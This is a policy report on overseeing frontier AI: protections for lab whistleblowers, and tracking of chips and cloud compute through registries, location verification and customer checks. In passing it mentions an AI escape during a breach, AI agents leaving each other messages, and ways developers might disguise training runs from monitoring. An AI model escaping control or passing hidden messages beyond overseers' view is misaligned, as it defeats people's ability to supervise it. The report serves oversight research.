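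Remedies matter because retaliation is common. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Of the employees publicly named as whistleblowers, 82 percent lost their jobs, quit under pressure or had their responsibilities significantly changed. AI researchers hold much of their wealth in their employer's shares, so back pay alone might replace only a small part of what they lose.

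### Dangers that break no law

Most whistleblower laws protect people who report lawbreaking. Suppose an engineer learns that a new model can help an amateur make a pathogen and that the company plans to release it anyway. If no law forbids the release, the engineer has no violation to report. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) says it is unclear whether American law would have protected an OpenAI employee who had foreseen the escape in the Hugging Face breach and told a government body.

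Federal employees are better protected than private ones. The Whistleblower Protection Act protects them when they report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, even if nobody has broken a law. *Veterans Affairs loses bid to block whistleblower who exposed flawed AI tool* (Santiago, 2026) describes a federal employee whose data showed that an AI tool was hurting veterans' claims. The department approved his blog and then let him go, and it has failed to block his case. Private employees rely on federal laws that cover particular kinds of wrongdoing and state laws that mostly protect reports of legal violations. New York is an exception, because its general whistleblower law also covers substantial and specific dangers to the public.

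OpenAI's contracts made this gap worse. Until 2024 the company asked departing employees to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that year, refused to sign and put nearly $2 million at risk. After press coverage, but without being forced by a court or regulator, OpenAI said it would not take anyone's earned shares.

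In June 2024 Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Six of them remained anonymous. They wrote that confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns" and that ordinary whistleblower law did not help because many of the risks were not yet illegal. As The Verge summarises their demands, companies should:

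- stop making or enforcing agreements that forbid criticism
- set up a verifiably anonymous way to report concerns
- let current and former staff raise concerns publicly
- not retaliate against people who do so

The letter asked companies for promises, which they could later withdraw. It also sought protection for people who make confidential information public after other routes have failed, which is more than most of the later bills offer.

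A month later, OpenAI employees told the SEC that they had filed a complaint about the company's severance and nondisclosure agreements, Press Herald (2024) reported. They could rely on an SEC rule that forbids anyone to obstruct people who want to report possible securities violations to the agency, including with a confidentiality agreement. It was therefore easier for the employees to complain that OpenAI was silencing them than to complain about the dangers they wanted to describe.

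### The laws and the main bill

| | California (SB 53) | AI Whistleblower Protection Act (proposed) | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets protection | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees; a later version adds contractors | Employees, contractors, former staff, job applicants and others | Employees and many other workers, such as agency staff |
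| What they may report | Violations of SB 53; specific and substantial dangers that result from a catastrophic risk | Violations of federal law; security vulnerabilities; substantial and specific dangers | Breaches of many EU laws, including the AI Act | Crimes, breaches of legal duties, and dangers to health, safety or the environment |
| To whom | State attorney general, federal authorities, managers, and colleagues who can investigate | Federal officials, Congress and the employer | Employer, national authorities and EU bodies; the public in some cases | Employer, listed regulators and MPs; others under stricter tests |
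| Status | In force since 1 January 2026 | In a Senate committee in June 2026 | In force for reports on the AI Act since 2 August 2026 | In force since 1999 |

California's law protects only some employees and covers only some dangers. A "covered employee" must have responsibility for the risk of critical safety incidents, which includes a safety researcher but probably not a data-centre technician who notices an unexplained training run. The danger must also come from a "catastrophic" risk as the law defines it. An employee who thinks a model could cause ten deaths, short of the 50 in that definition, would have to find a violation of law to report. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) attributes part of this narrowness to late amendments that restricted eligibility and weakened the safeguards. Earlier drafts covered contractors and unpaid advisers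 working on these risks, but the final text does not.

California's protections for AI whistleblowers have some force. The state's general labour law protects employees not covered by SB 53's own whistleblower provisions if they report a violation, including a violation of SB 53. SB 53 also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, update the employee who made a report each month, and tell the company's directors about reports every quarter. If a covered employee shows that a protected report contributed to a dismissal, the company must meet a demanding standard, proving by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. From 2027 the attorney general must publish anonymised figures on these reports each year, which should give the first real data on how many people use the law.

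In California, employees' reports go to the attorney general, while companies send their risk summaries and incident reports to the Office of Emergency Services. Unless the two offices compare reports, the attorney general's lawyers may not know that a company's account differs from an employee's.

Senator Chuck Grassley and five other senators from both parties introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in the U.S. Senate on 15 May 2025. It would protect employees who report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health, public safety or national security, a standard that already applies to federal employees. An employee who suffered retaliation would complain to the Labor Department and could sue in federal court if the department did not act. According to Congress.wiki, remedies would include reinstatement and double back pay, and the bill would ban contracts that waive these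 rights.

In June 2026, LegisLetter's *S. 1792* listed the bill as still in committee, 13 months after it was referred there. That month, Grassley and Chris Coons, a Democrat, offered nearly identical text, extended to cover contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. The discussion draft of the Great American AI Act also contained a section on retaliation. None of these had become law by late August, and Sayidali and colleagues were still urging Congress to improve the details. They consider the federal standard much better than California's because courts have not read "substantial and specific" to require a catastrophe. The bill would fill most of the legal gap, but it offers no rewards and creates no office with the expertise to assess employees' reports.

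The European Union partly avoids the gap by making more of the dangers illegal. The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so an employee who sees a company ignore such a risk can often report a breach. The EU AI Office opened an encrypted tool for these reports in November 2025. Employees can report anonymously in any official EU language and check an inbox for replies. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's Whistleblower Directive has protected people who report breaches of the AI Act. An employer that punishes such a person has to prove that it had another reason. The directive also protects people who go public if the authorities do not act in time, or if they reasonably believe the danger is imminent.

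An engineer in San Francisco can write to the EU's AI Office, but a European court would probably have little power over a Californian employer that dismissed the engineer for it. The EU AI Act's duties also mainly concern models that companies put on the EU market, so an employee worried about a model that the company keeps for itself may have trouble identifying a breach.

Britain's Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998 protects a worker who reasonably believes that a disclosure is in the public interest and tends to show a danger to someone's health or safety, even if no one has broken a law. Employers can't contract out of it, and employment tribunals can award unlimited compensation. The act matters for frontier AI because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. Workers who report outside the company are safest going to someone on an official list, which includes MPs and dozens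 of regulators. AISI, the public body most likely to understand the report, was not on that list in 2025, so a worker who went to it would face stricter tests, like those for going to a newspaper. Adding AISI would be an easy improvement, because ministers could do it without a new act of Parliament.

### The dismissals of 2026

In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive who had opposed its plan to allow AI erotica on ChatGPT. OpenAI said that she had sexually discriminated against a male colleague and that her dismissal was unrelated to her objections. She called the accusation "absolutely false", according to KFGO's *At OpenAI, alarm bells came from three different employees this week*. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody can prove that such a dismissal is retaliation, and that the remaining staff decide for themselves why it happened.

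A larger dispute followed on 1 October, when the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, three members of its safety staff. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face breach. Korbak was also the technical contact for METR, the evaluation group that OpenAI had asked to examine it independently.

OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three researchers violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes a company statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". OpenAI alleged a pattern of misconduct but did not publish the details. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), the company suspected them of leaking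 model designs to an outside expert. Constantin reports that OpenAI had checked their personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

The three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI, and each describes a different reason for the dismissal. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports two of these accounts. Korbak said the company told him it was because of how he communicated with METR, but did not put this in writing. He replied that "talking to METR was my job". Wang said the company accused her of accessing an executive's email. She had received that access for recruiting work and had asked the IT department to remove it, but it had not done so. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*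 (Koch, 2026) reports that Balesni, who was working on an agreement between companies to keep AI reasoning readable, said OpenAI told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations.

Outsiders can't settle this without OpenAI's evidence. A company may have a legitimate reason to dismiss someone who sends model designs to an outsider in disappearing messages. But using disappearing messages is weak evidence of a leak, because many people who work in security leave them on by default. The timing looked bad because OpenAI had signed the White House accord, which included a commitment to outside auditing, on 29 September. Casar's group asked OpenAI to explain by 13 November what the three had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal.

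Even if the researchers' account is fully correct, existing law might not help them much. METR and Redwood are private organisations, so information given to them does not count as a report to the attorney general or a federal authority under SB 53. The federal bill would leave the researchers in a similar position. The three could rely on warnings they gave their managers, but they would have to show that those warnings concerned a catastrophic risk or a violation and contributed to their dismissal. They wrote in their letter of 8 October that they feared OpenAI would use the firings to justify giving auditors less access. As governments come to rely on outside auditors, a law that protects employees who talk to officials but not those who talk to auditors leaves some of the most useful disclosures unprotected. Congress or California could fix this by treating an auditor that a developer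 hires under a safety commitment as an authorised recipient of reports.

In September another researcher, Coxon, instead resigned from Anthropic and published his resignation letter. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe it could kill us all", and a senior colleague publicly agreed (Gold, Goillandeau and Goldman, 2026, *‘Gambling with our lives’*). The letter had more than 100 million views within days. The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026) credits it with bringing three senators who had disagreed about AI to support the same bill. The letter had more political effect than most confidential tips could have. But officials mainly learned from it what insiders believe, and they would usually need something more specific to open an investigation, such as a dated test result or the name of a project.

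### Whether rewards help

The SEC's award programme, which Congress created in 2010, pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the money collected in cases where the penalties exceed $1 million. In the 2024 financial year the SEC received almost 25,000 tips and paid about $255 million to 47 people, an average of more than $5 million each. Two people sent over 14,000 of the tips, and without those the SEC made roughly one award for every 230 tips.

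This ratio does not measure how many tips were useful, because awards often come years after the tip, and a tip that leads to a small fine or a quiet correction earns no award. But an agency that opens a channel for tips should expect to read many reports for each one that leads to a major case. An AI office would receive far fewer reports, since only several thousand people work at the leading developers, but it would need technical staff to read them.

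There is decent evidence that rewards bring more information. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41 percent of the frauds in health care, where a federal law lets people who expose fraud against the government keep part of the money recovered, compared with 14 percent in other industries. This comparison alone is not conclusive, because health care differs from other industries in many ways. Aiyesha Dey, Jonas Heese and Gerardo Pérez-Cavazos (2021) compared American courts that treated such whistleblowers more and less generously. Stronger incentives led to more lawsuits, and also to a larger share that the government joined or that ended in a settlement, which suggests that the extra cases were not mostly junk. British financial regulators had concluded in 2014 that there was no empirical evidence that rewards increased the number or quality of disclosures, but the 2021 study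 is better evidence because it tests the question directly.

The SEC's formula would not work well for frontier AI, however. The highest fine for a violation of SB 53 is $1 million, so a 30 percent award would be at most $300,000, far less than Kokotajlo put at risk. A near miss might bring no fine, and therefore no award, although it could be the most valuable thing an employee ever reports. Fixed awards from a public fund, based on how much the information helped, would work better. Protection against retaliation should probably come first, since most people who stay silent seem to have more to fear than to gain from reporting. Rewards could also tempt an employee to let a small problem grow until it would earn a larger award, so a fund should pay more for early reports.

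### Leaks, mistakes and unprepared officials

Companies object that whistleblower laws could expose trade secrets. The US Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects someone who confidentially discloses a trade secret to an official or a lawyer, but only if they do so solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. An employee who reports a danger that breaks no law may therefore have no protection against a trade secret claim. Congress could extend the immunity to reports of substantial and specific dangers, and still require confidentiality to keep the secrets from competitors.

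An employee who wants to report that a model gives good instructions for making a pathogen should not have to email the instructions. A receiving office could at first ask only for the date of the test, the model's name and where the company keeps the results, then send cleared experts to examine them. Publicly disclosing such instructions is harder to justify than disclosing an executive's false statement, so a law could protect employees who publicly disclose that a danger exists without protecting publication of the instructions.

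Some reports will be wrong, and a few will be malicious. An employee who saw one alarming transcript may not know that a colleague has already fixed the problem, and someone facing dismissal for poor work may claim a safety concern to keep their job. Whistleblower laws usually protect anyone with a reasonable belief, even a mistaken one, but not people who knowingly lie. The EU directive requires penalties for knowingly false reports. The harm from a false report also depends on how officials respond. If they treat a tip as a reason to request logs, a false one takes up some of the company's staff time. If they could block a release on the word of one anonymous person, a rival or a resentful employee could do serious damage.

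Officials may also lack the expertise to understand a tip or the security clearance to hear it. A lawyer in an attorney general's office may not see why it matters that AI agents have been leaving each other messages. The government's hacking benchmarks are classified, so an employee with clearance who believed a company had cheated on them could not lawfully tell a state official or a journalist. Intelligence agencies have a procedure for such cases. An employee takes an urgent concern to an inspector general, an internal watchdog with cleared staff, who has 14 days to decide whether it is credible. If it is, the head of the agency has seven days to pass it to the intelligence committees of Congress.

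A similar office for AI could borrow technical staff from the government's AI testing centre at NIST and be able to report directly to Congress. It would need that ability because President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025, and an administration may not want to hear that a favoured company has misled it. Employees also need advice before they decide whether to report. The AI Whistleblower Initiative, which Koch founded, runs Third Opinion, a service that helps employees ask independent experts a question without revealing confidential information. Some will learn that their worry is unfounded, so officials won't have to investigate it.

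## Tracking chips and cloud customers

Company filings, government tests and employees' tips mostly concern developers that officials already know about. To find others, officials can look for their hardware. Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, and the firms that make, sell, house and power those chips keep records that the developer doesn't control.

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons why compute is easier to govern than data or algorithms. Large amounts of it are detectable, because they fill big buildings and use a lot of electricity. It is excludable, because a seller can refuse to supply someone, whereas anyone can copy an algorithm once it is public. It is quantifiable, because officials can count chips and work out how much computation those chips can perform. And its supply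 chain is concentrated in a few companies. The Dutch company ASML makes the only machines that can print the finest circuits, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of the leading chips, and Nvidia designs most of those used for AI.

Nvidia's dominance has weakened somewhat since 2024. Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, with the chip company Broadcom. According to Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI's growth, Broadcom's TPU shipments in the third quarter of 2026 had the computing power of 2 million H100s, the 2022 Nvidia chip that serves as the usual unit of comparison. A government that watched only Nvidia's sales would miss these chips.

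### How many chips a training run needs

An H100 can do about 10^15 operations a second at the precision commonly used in training. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for one another, so a developer might get 40 percent of that, or 4 × 10^14. A training run of 10^26 operations, the threshold in California and New York, therefore takes:

10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds

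A day has 86,400 seconds, so this is about 2.9 million chip-days. A developer could finish the run in 100 days with 29,000 chips, or in 290 days with 10,000. With 1,000 chips it would take almost eight years, and the model would be obsolete long before it was ready.

The table applies the same calculation to other thresholds. It assumes that each chip uses 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, and rents for $2 an hour.

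| Training run | Chips needed for 100 days | Power | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 operations | 29 | 40 kilowatts | $140,000 |
| 10^25 operations | 2,900 | 4 megawatts | $14 million |
| 10^26 operations | 29,000 | 40 megawatts | $140 million |
| 10^27 operations | 290,000 | 400 megawatts | $1.4 billion |

Forty megawatts is roughly what 33,000 American homes use. A developer can't hide that much power use from the electricity company, but an ordinary data centre that stores photographs or processes payments can use as much. Officials who noticed it would still have to find out what was in the building.

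President Biden's reporting threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences was 10^23 operations, and governments have no realistic way to detect a training run that small. Twenty-nine chips are enough for one. They fit in four servers, and a small company could afford to rent them. The reporting duty therefore relied almost entirely on developers' honesty.

Hardware records are also of limited use for watching the largest companies. A developer with a million H100s could start a 10^26 run on 3 percent of them without changing its total holdings. Compute records are better for finding an unknown developer than for learning what a known one is doing. The number of chips a developer needs also falls over time. With chips 2.5 times as fast as an H100, the same run would need about 12,000 instead of 29,000, and better algorithms reduce the compute that a given capability requires.

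### Registries and data-centre reports

The simplest record is a list of who owns which chips. Sastry and colleagues suggest an international registry to which makers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer, with a unique identifier on each chip. A regulator could add up each owner's chips and ask anyone with enough for a frontier training run what the chips were for. A buyer could split an order among shell companies, so the registry would also have to record who ultimately owned each company.

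The number of chips to track is manageable. American states already register more than 280 million vehicles, while the world's AI chips amounted to about 20 million H100-equivalents in April 2026, judging by a correction in Epoch AI's *Changelog*. Epoch had failed to subtract some of Oracle's chips from another category, which inflated its total by around 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5 percent. That is enough computing power for 34 simultaneous training runs of 10^26 operations, each lasting 100 days. Public estimates like Epoch's are useful for comparing countries or very large companies, but they are much too rough to reveal one secret project.

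Governments can also ask data centre owners to report large computing clusters. Biden's 2023 order required this for any cluster in one data centre that had fast internal connections and could do 10^20 operations a second. That is 100,000 chips doing 10^15 operations a second each, over three times as many as the 10^26 run in the table needs. If a developer had failed to report such a run, officials would not have learned of it from the data centre's owner. A threshold of around 10,000 chips would have been more useful.

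Both kinds of record depend on someone telling the truth about where chips go after the first sale.

### How many chips smugglers divert

The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner's October 2026 interview with the researcher Jacob Feldgoise, explains why smugglers get around these controls. American companies design most of the chips but have them made abroad, where US police have little reach. A chip may then pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and smugglers can divert it at any of these sales.

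Nobody knows how many chips smugglers have moved. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates, with 90 percent confidence, that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents reached China illegally by the end of 2025. Its median estimate is 660,000, about a third of all China's AI compute and enough for more than 20 simultaneous training runs of 10^26 operations each. Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000 of these. Epoch infers the rest from estimates of undetected smuggling, which is why the range is so wide. CNAS's *New Paper Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2025) summarises an earlier paper that estimated smuggling in 2024 alone at between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips.

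Customs data give a partial check. According to a September 2026 analysis in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Countries often record the same trade differently, so the $3.2 billion gap doesn't prove smuggling, but it is a good reason to investigate, and anyone can find it in published statistics.

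Individual smuggling cases can be very large. In March 2026 the US Justice Department charged three people with illegally sending $2.5 billion worth of American servers and AI technology to China, according to a June 2026 report by Sputnik, a Russian state news agency, which cites NBC. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* describes a Bloomberg report that smugglers moved more than 8,000 AI chips to Russia in six months through an Indian pharmaceutical company.

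On 3 December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) reports that he had not acknowledged this before. In May 2025 he had said there was no evidence of diversion. He blamed a "very complicated" supply chain, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026). Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026) reports that Huang maintained Nvidia had complied with export controls. Senators also asked about Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company.

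Huang's two statements show the risk of relying on chipmakers' own knowledge. Nvidia knows its direct customers but not necessarily who those customers serve. Because it gets paid for a chip whoever ends up using it, it has limited commercial reason to look further unless the law requires it.

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can find smuggled chips through trade and licensing data, intelligence, tips from industry, companies' voluntary disclosures, and visits to buyers abroad, according to Tavenner. US authorities have also hidden tracking devices in some shipments that they thought smugglers might divert, according to a 2025 Reuters report quoted in Reason's *Trump's Tracking of AI Chip Shipments Exposes Flaws in His Export Control* (2025). A tracker can lead investigators to a smuggler's warehouse, but only if they suspected the shipment beforehand. Transformer's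 *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* describes the bureau's resources as extremely constrained.

### Location verification

Location verification is a technical check that an exported chip is in or near the place where its owner declared it to be. The most promising version times a signal:

1. A trusted server in a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number.
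2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends it back.
3. The landmark checks the signature and measures how long the reply took.

Light travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond through optical fibre. If the reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the request, the round trip is at most 2,000 kilometres, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometres of the sender. It is probably much closer, because cables bend and network equipment adds delay.

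The operator of a chip can delay its replies but can't make them travel faster than light, so the test can prove that a chip is near a landmark but not that it is far away. If a company says its chips are in Singapore but they are really in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres away, the round trip between the chips and a landmark in Singapore would take at least 26 milliseconds. A reply within 10 milliseconds would therefore clear the company. The test would be harder to use in Hanoi, which is only about 150 kilometres from China. A reply would have to arrive within about 1.5 milliseconds to rule out a chip across the border, and ordinary network delays could easily exceed that.

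IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* concludes that chipmakers could soon add such a check fairly cheaply, through software alone. IAPS considers it much less precise than GPS but harder to fake. A smuggler with a radio transmitter can imitate GPS satellites, but relaying a landmark's signal to a distant chip only delays the reply.

*Tracking AI Chips*, published in September 2026 by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), is a longer assessment. It judged each method by whether officials could verify its results and whether it was accurate, secure and repeatable. Only signal timing and physical inspections passed. Video inspections, mailing chips to an inspector, inventory software and other ways of locating a chip all fell short on security. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than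 signal timing did, though this result depends on the researchers' assumptions about costs and how smugglers behave.

They still recommend inspections for following up leads. A chip that doesn't reply may be in China, but it may also be broken, in storage or behind a badly configured firewall. If 1 percent of a million exported chips failed to reply in a given month, BIS would have 10,000 to account for. Most would probably be in a few places, because chips are installed in servers in data centres. Even so, an agency with few inspectors would have to choose which sites to visit, and any smuggler caught this way would already have delivered the chips.

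CSET also advises making a single body responsible for knowing where each chip should be, however often the chip changes hands. Otherwise the first buyer could say it had sold the chip, and the second could say nobody had told it about the check. A BIS-certified third party would run the landmarks, so that chipmakers did not police their own sales. Overall, the researchers judge that the system would produce leads and raise smugglers' costs, but that it has serious shortcomings that are mostly missing from the debate.

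Signal timing can't locate chips that have already been smuggled unless someone updates their software, which a smuggler has no reason to do. A buyer who extracts a chip's secret key could have another device answer in its place. A chip can also run offline for months, which would look suspicious but wouldn't reveal its location.

### The Chip Security Act

Representative Bill Huizenga, a Republican, introduced the Chip Security Act with seven colleagues from both parties on 15 May 2025 (U.S. Congress, *Chip Security Act*, 2025). It would require exported AI chips to have a mechanism for checking whether anyone has diverted them. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised version by 42 votes to none on 26 March 2026 (The Lobby News, *Chip Security Act*). Supporters say the bill carries out a recommendation in President Trump's AI Action Plan (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman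 Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026).

The bill had not become law by early December 2026. Its best chance is to be included in the annual defence bill, as one of three chip-security measures under consideration. On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, signalled his support for a set of chip bills for the first time, according to a Politico report in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026).

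The committee's text requires less than the phrase "chip tracking" suggests. The Commerce Department could choose periodic audits at the buyer's site instead of signal timing, and it would have a year to require any mechanism, compared with 180 days in the original bill. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) calculates that stronger mechanisms might not become compulsory for about four years. Rehman has no legal training but quotes the text at length. Rehman also objects that "periodic" inspections need not be unannounced, so a company could prepare for them by moving chips between sites. This objection is sound, and it is one reason to prefer a remote check that officials can repeat at any time.

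The bill would let Commerce keep a record of the location and user of every advanced chip exported, but would not require it to. This neglected clause may matter more than the location technology, because the record would let officials see how many chips each foreign buyer had accumulated. A location check alone could confirm that a chip was in Malaysia, but would not help anyone notice that one customer there had bought 30,000 of them. IAPS also advises combining location checks with a central registry.

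The industry has given conflicting accounts of whether location checks would work. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, called the bill's requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia's staff privately told him they could do it, though never in writing. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarises his account, which first appeared in *MIT Technology Review*. Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm it. Sputnik reported that three companies that develop location technology told Congress that better checks would speed up export approvals and increase chip sales. The companies acknowledged that they would profit from the bill.

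Nvidia already offers something close to a location check. Its Fleet Intelligence software, announced in December 2025, lets customers monitor their chips across data centres and can indicate which country a chip is in, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible* (2026). Nvidia would not say whether the software could prevent smuggling. A smuggler would not install it, though an honest company might use it to find servers that a contractor had moved without permission.

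Opponents also raise privacy and security objections to building any tracking into chips. More fundamentally, a chip can stay where it should be while someone in another country uses it. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore that could be running a cloud service for an American company or training a model for an intermediary with ties to China. Officials need to know who the customer is to tell the two apart.

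### Verifying cloud customers

Cloud providers rent out computers over the internet, so a developer can train a model without buying chips. For years, this was a large gap in US export controls. BIS concluded in 2009 and again in 2014 that renting out computing power was not an export. The law firm Wiley's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that data centres could therefore lawfully serve customers in countries that the same chips could not be shipped to.

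Banks have to establish who their customers are before opening an account. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, proposed applying the same duty to companies that rent out large amounts of compute. Their plan has four parts:

- a compute threshold that the government can change as technology develops, high enough to leave ordinary customers alone
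- clear rules on what records providers keep and which high-risk customers they report
- enough government staff and expertise to design and enforce the scheme
- agreements with other countries, so that customers can't avoid it by renting abroad

Verification would also let a government act more precisely than it could with a ban on chip exports. The government could stop one dangerous customer from renting compute without restricting everyone else in that customer's country.

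In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required American cloud providers and foreign resellers of their services to verify foreign customers' identities and find out who ultimately owned those customers. The companies would have had to record names, addresses, payment details and IP addresses, and tell the department about any transaction that could let a foreign customer train a large AI model with potential for malicious hacking. The department had not finished the rule when Biden left office in January 2025, and Trump then revoked the 2023 order that was the basis for the rule's AI reporting requirement.

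The proposal covered only foreign customers because it grew out of concern about foreign hackers. A provider would not have had to report an American start-up that rented 29,000 chips for a secret training run. That is a serious omission for a government trying to learn about every frontier developer, since many of the dangers don't depend on the developer's nationality. In principle, it would be simple to cover domestic customers too, by requiring providers to report anyone who rented more than a set amount.

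A narrower rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a company needs a licence to export advanced chips if it knows they will go to a data centre that supplies significant computing power to Chinese-headquartered companies, or to companies from certain other countries under US arms embargoes. Data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories have to investigate their customers, including their indirect ownership. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees an unusual risk of smuggling. US-headquartered companies are exempt from those country licences if the exporter files reports.

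According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), "significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. BIS calculates a chip's score by multiplying the trillions of operations the chip can do per second by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. At the 40 percent rate used above, those chips would need about a year to complete a training run of 10^25 operations and more than ten years for one of 10^26. The threshold therefore covers customers far too small to train a frontier model, which makes sense because BIS also wants to stop them from running one.

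Providers can't avoid the threshold by spreading a customer across several sites, because BIS adds together data centres that share work over a network. It is less clear how well providers can recognise a shell company. A Chinese developer could rent through a firm in Dubai with a local director, and the provider would have to trace money or staff to find the connection. Data centres already serving such companies have until mid-February 2027 to get a licence, so there is little evidence yet of how the rule works.

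Despite its length, the rule also gives the government limited information, because a data centre will keep much of what it learns about its customers in its own files unless it applies for a licence or BIS investigates. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the US government can't know how China uses compute without some form of customer verification, even if it doesn't want to obstruct that use. Regular reports on the largest customers would be more useful for this purpose than a duty on providers to be careful.

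BIS exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose videos for a social media feed. Applying that exemption requires knowing what the customer is using the chips for, as well as who the customer is.

### Finding out what the chips are doing

Cloud providers could answer part of that question without reading a customer's code or data. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim et al., 2024) argues that providers could act as intermediaries between developers and regulators by securing models, keeping records, verifying what customers do and helping to enforce rules. The methods it examines include compute accounting and workload classification.

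Compute accounting uses the provider's billing records. If a customer rents 5,000 H100s for 60 days, and each chip can do about 10^15 operations per second, the most the customer could do with them is 5,000 × 60 × 86,400 × 10^15, or about 2.6 × 10^25 operations. The provider can therefore rule out a 10^26-operation run on those chips without examining what the customer did. But it wouldn't know if the customer had rented another 20,000 chips from three competitors. Only a government or other body that received reports from all the providers could calculate the customer's total.

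Workload classification means working out what type of task chips are running from how they behave. When a developer trains a large model, thousands of chips usually run at high load for weeks and exchange large amounts of data at regular intervals, because each chip's next calculations depend on the others' results. When a company runs a finished model for the public, smaller groups of chips work separately and their use rises and falls with demand. A cloud provider could see these patterns in power use and network traffic.

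The patterns have become less distinct since 2024 because developers now do more of their training by rewarding a model's successful attempts at problems. Most of that work is running the model, which looks much like serving customers. A developer that wanted to hide a training run could also add irregular pauses or pointless calculations, although these would make the run slower and more expensive. Classification is therefore reliable enough for choosing which customers to question, but not for proving a violation.

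Reports from cloud providers are less reliable for the largest developers. Google owns data centres, designs chips, rents out compute and trains frontier models, so it would be reporting on itself. A provider that depends on one developer for much of its revenue would also be reluctant to report on that developer. For these companies, a government would need its own inspectors or a way to check records without trusting the provider.

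Yonadav Shavit's *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposed a way for a government, or another country, to check that a developer had obeyed rules about large training runs. Software built into each chip would occasionally record a fingerprint of the model weights held in its memory. The developer would keep a detailed account of each training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate copies of the model. Inspectors would also track the supply of chips so that nobody could build up a large unmonitored stock.

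Inspectors would then select some chips and ask the developer to show which training run produced each fingerprint. They could repeat short stretches of that run to see whether the claimed data and settings produce the claimed weights. A developer that had secretly trained a different model would have fingerprints it couldn't explain.

Inspectors would not need to check many chips to detect a large secret run. Suppose a country has a million monitored chips and a secret run uses 29,000 of them, or 2.9 percent. If inspectors checked 100 chips at random, the chance of finding at least one from the run would be 1 − 0.971^100, or about 95 percent. If the run used only 290 chips, the chance would fall to about 3 percent. This assumes that every chip in the run recorded a fingerprint and that nobody tampered with the software or removed chips before the inspection.

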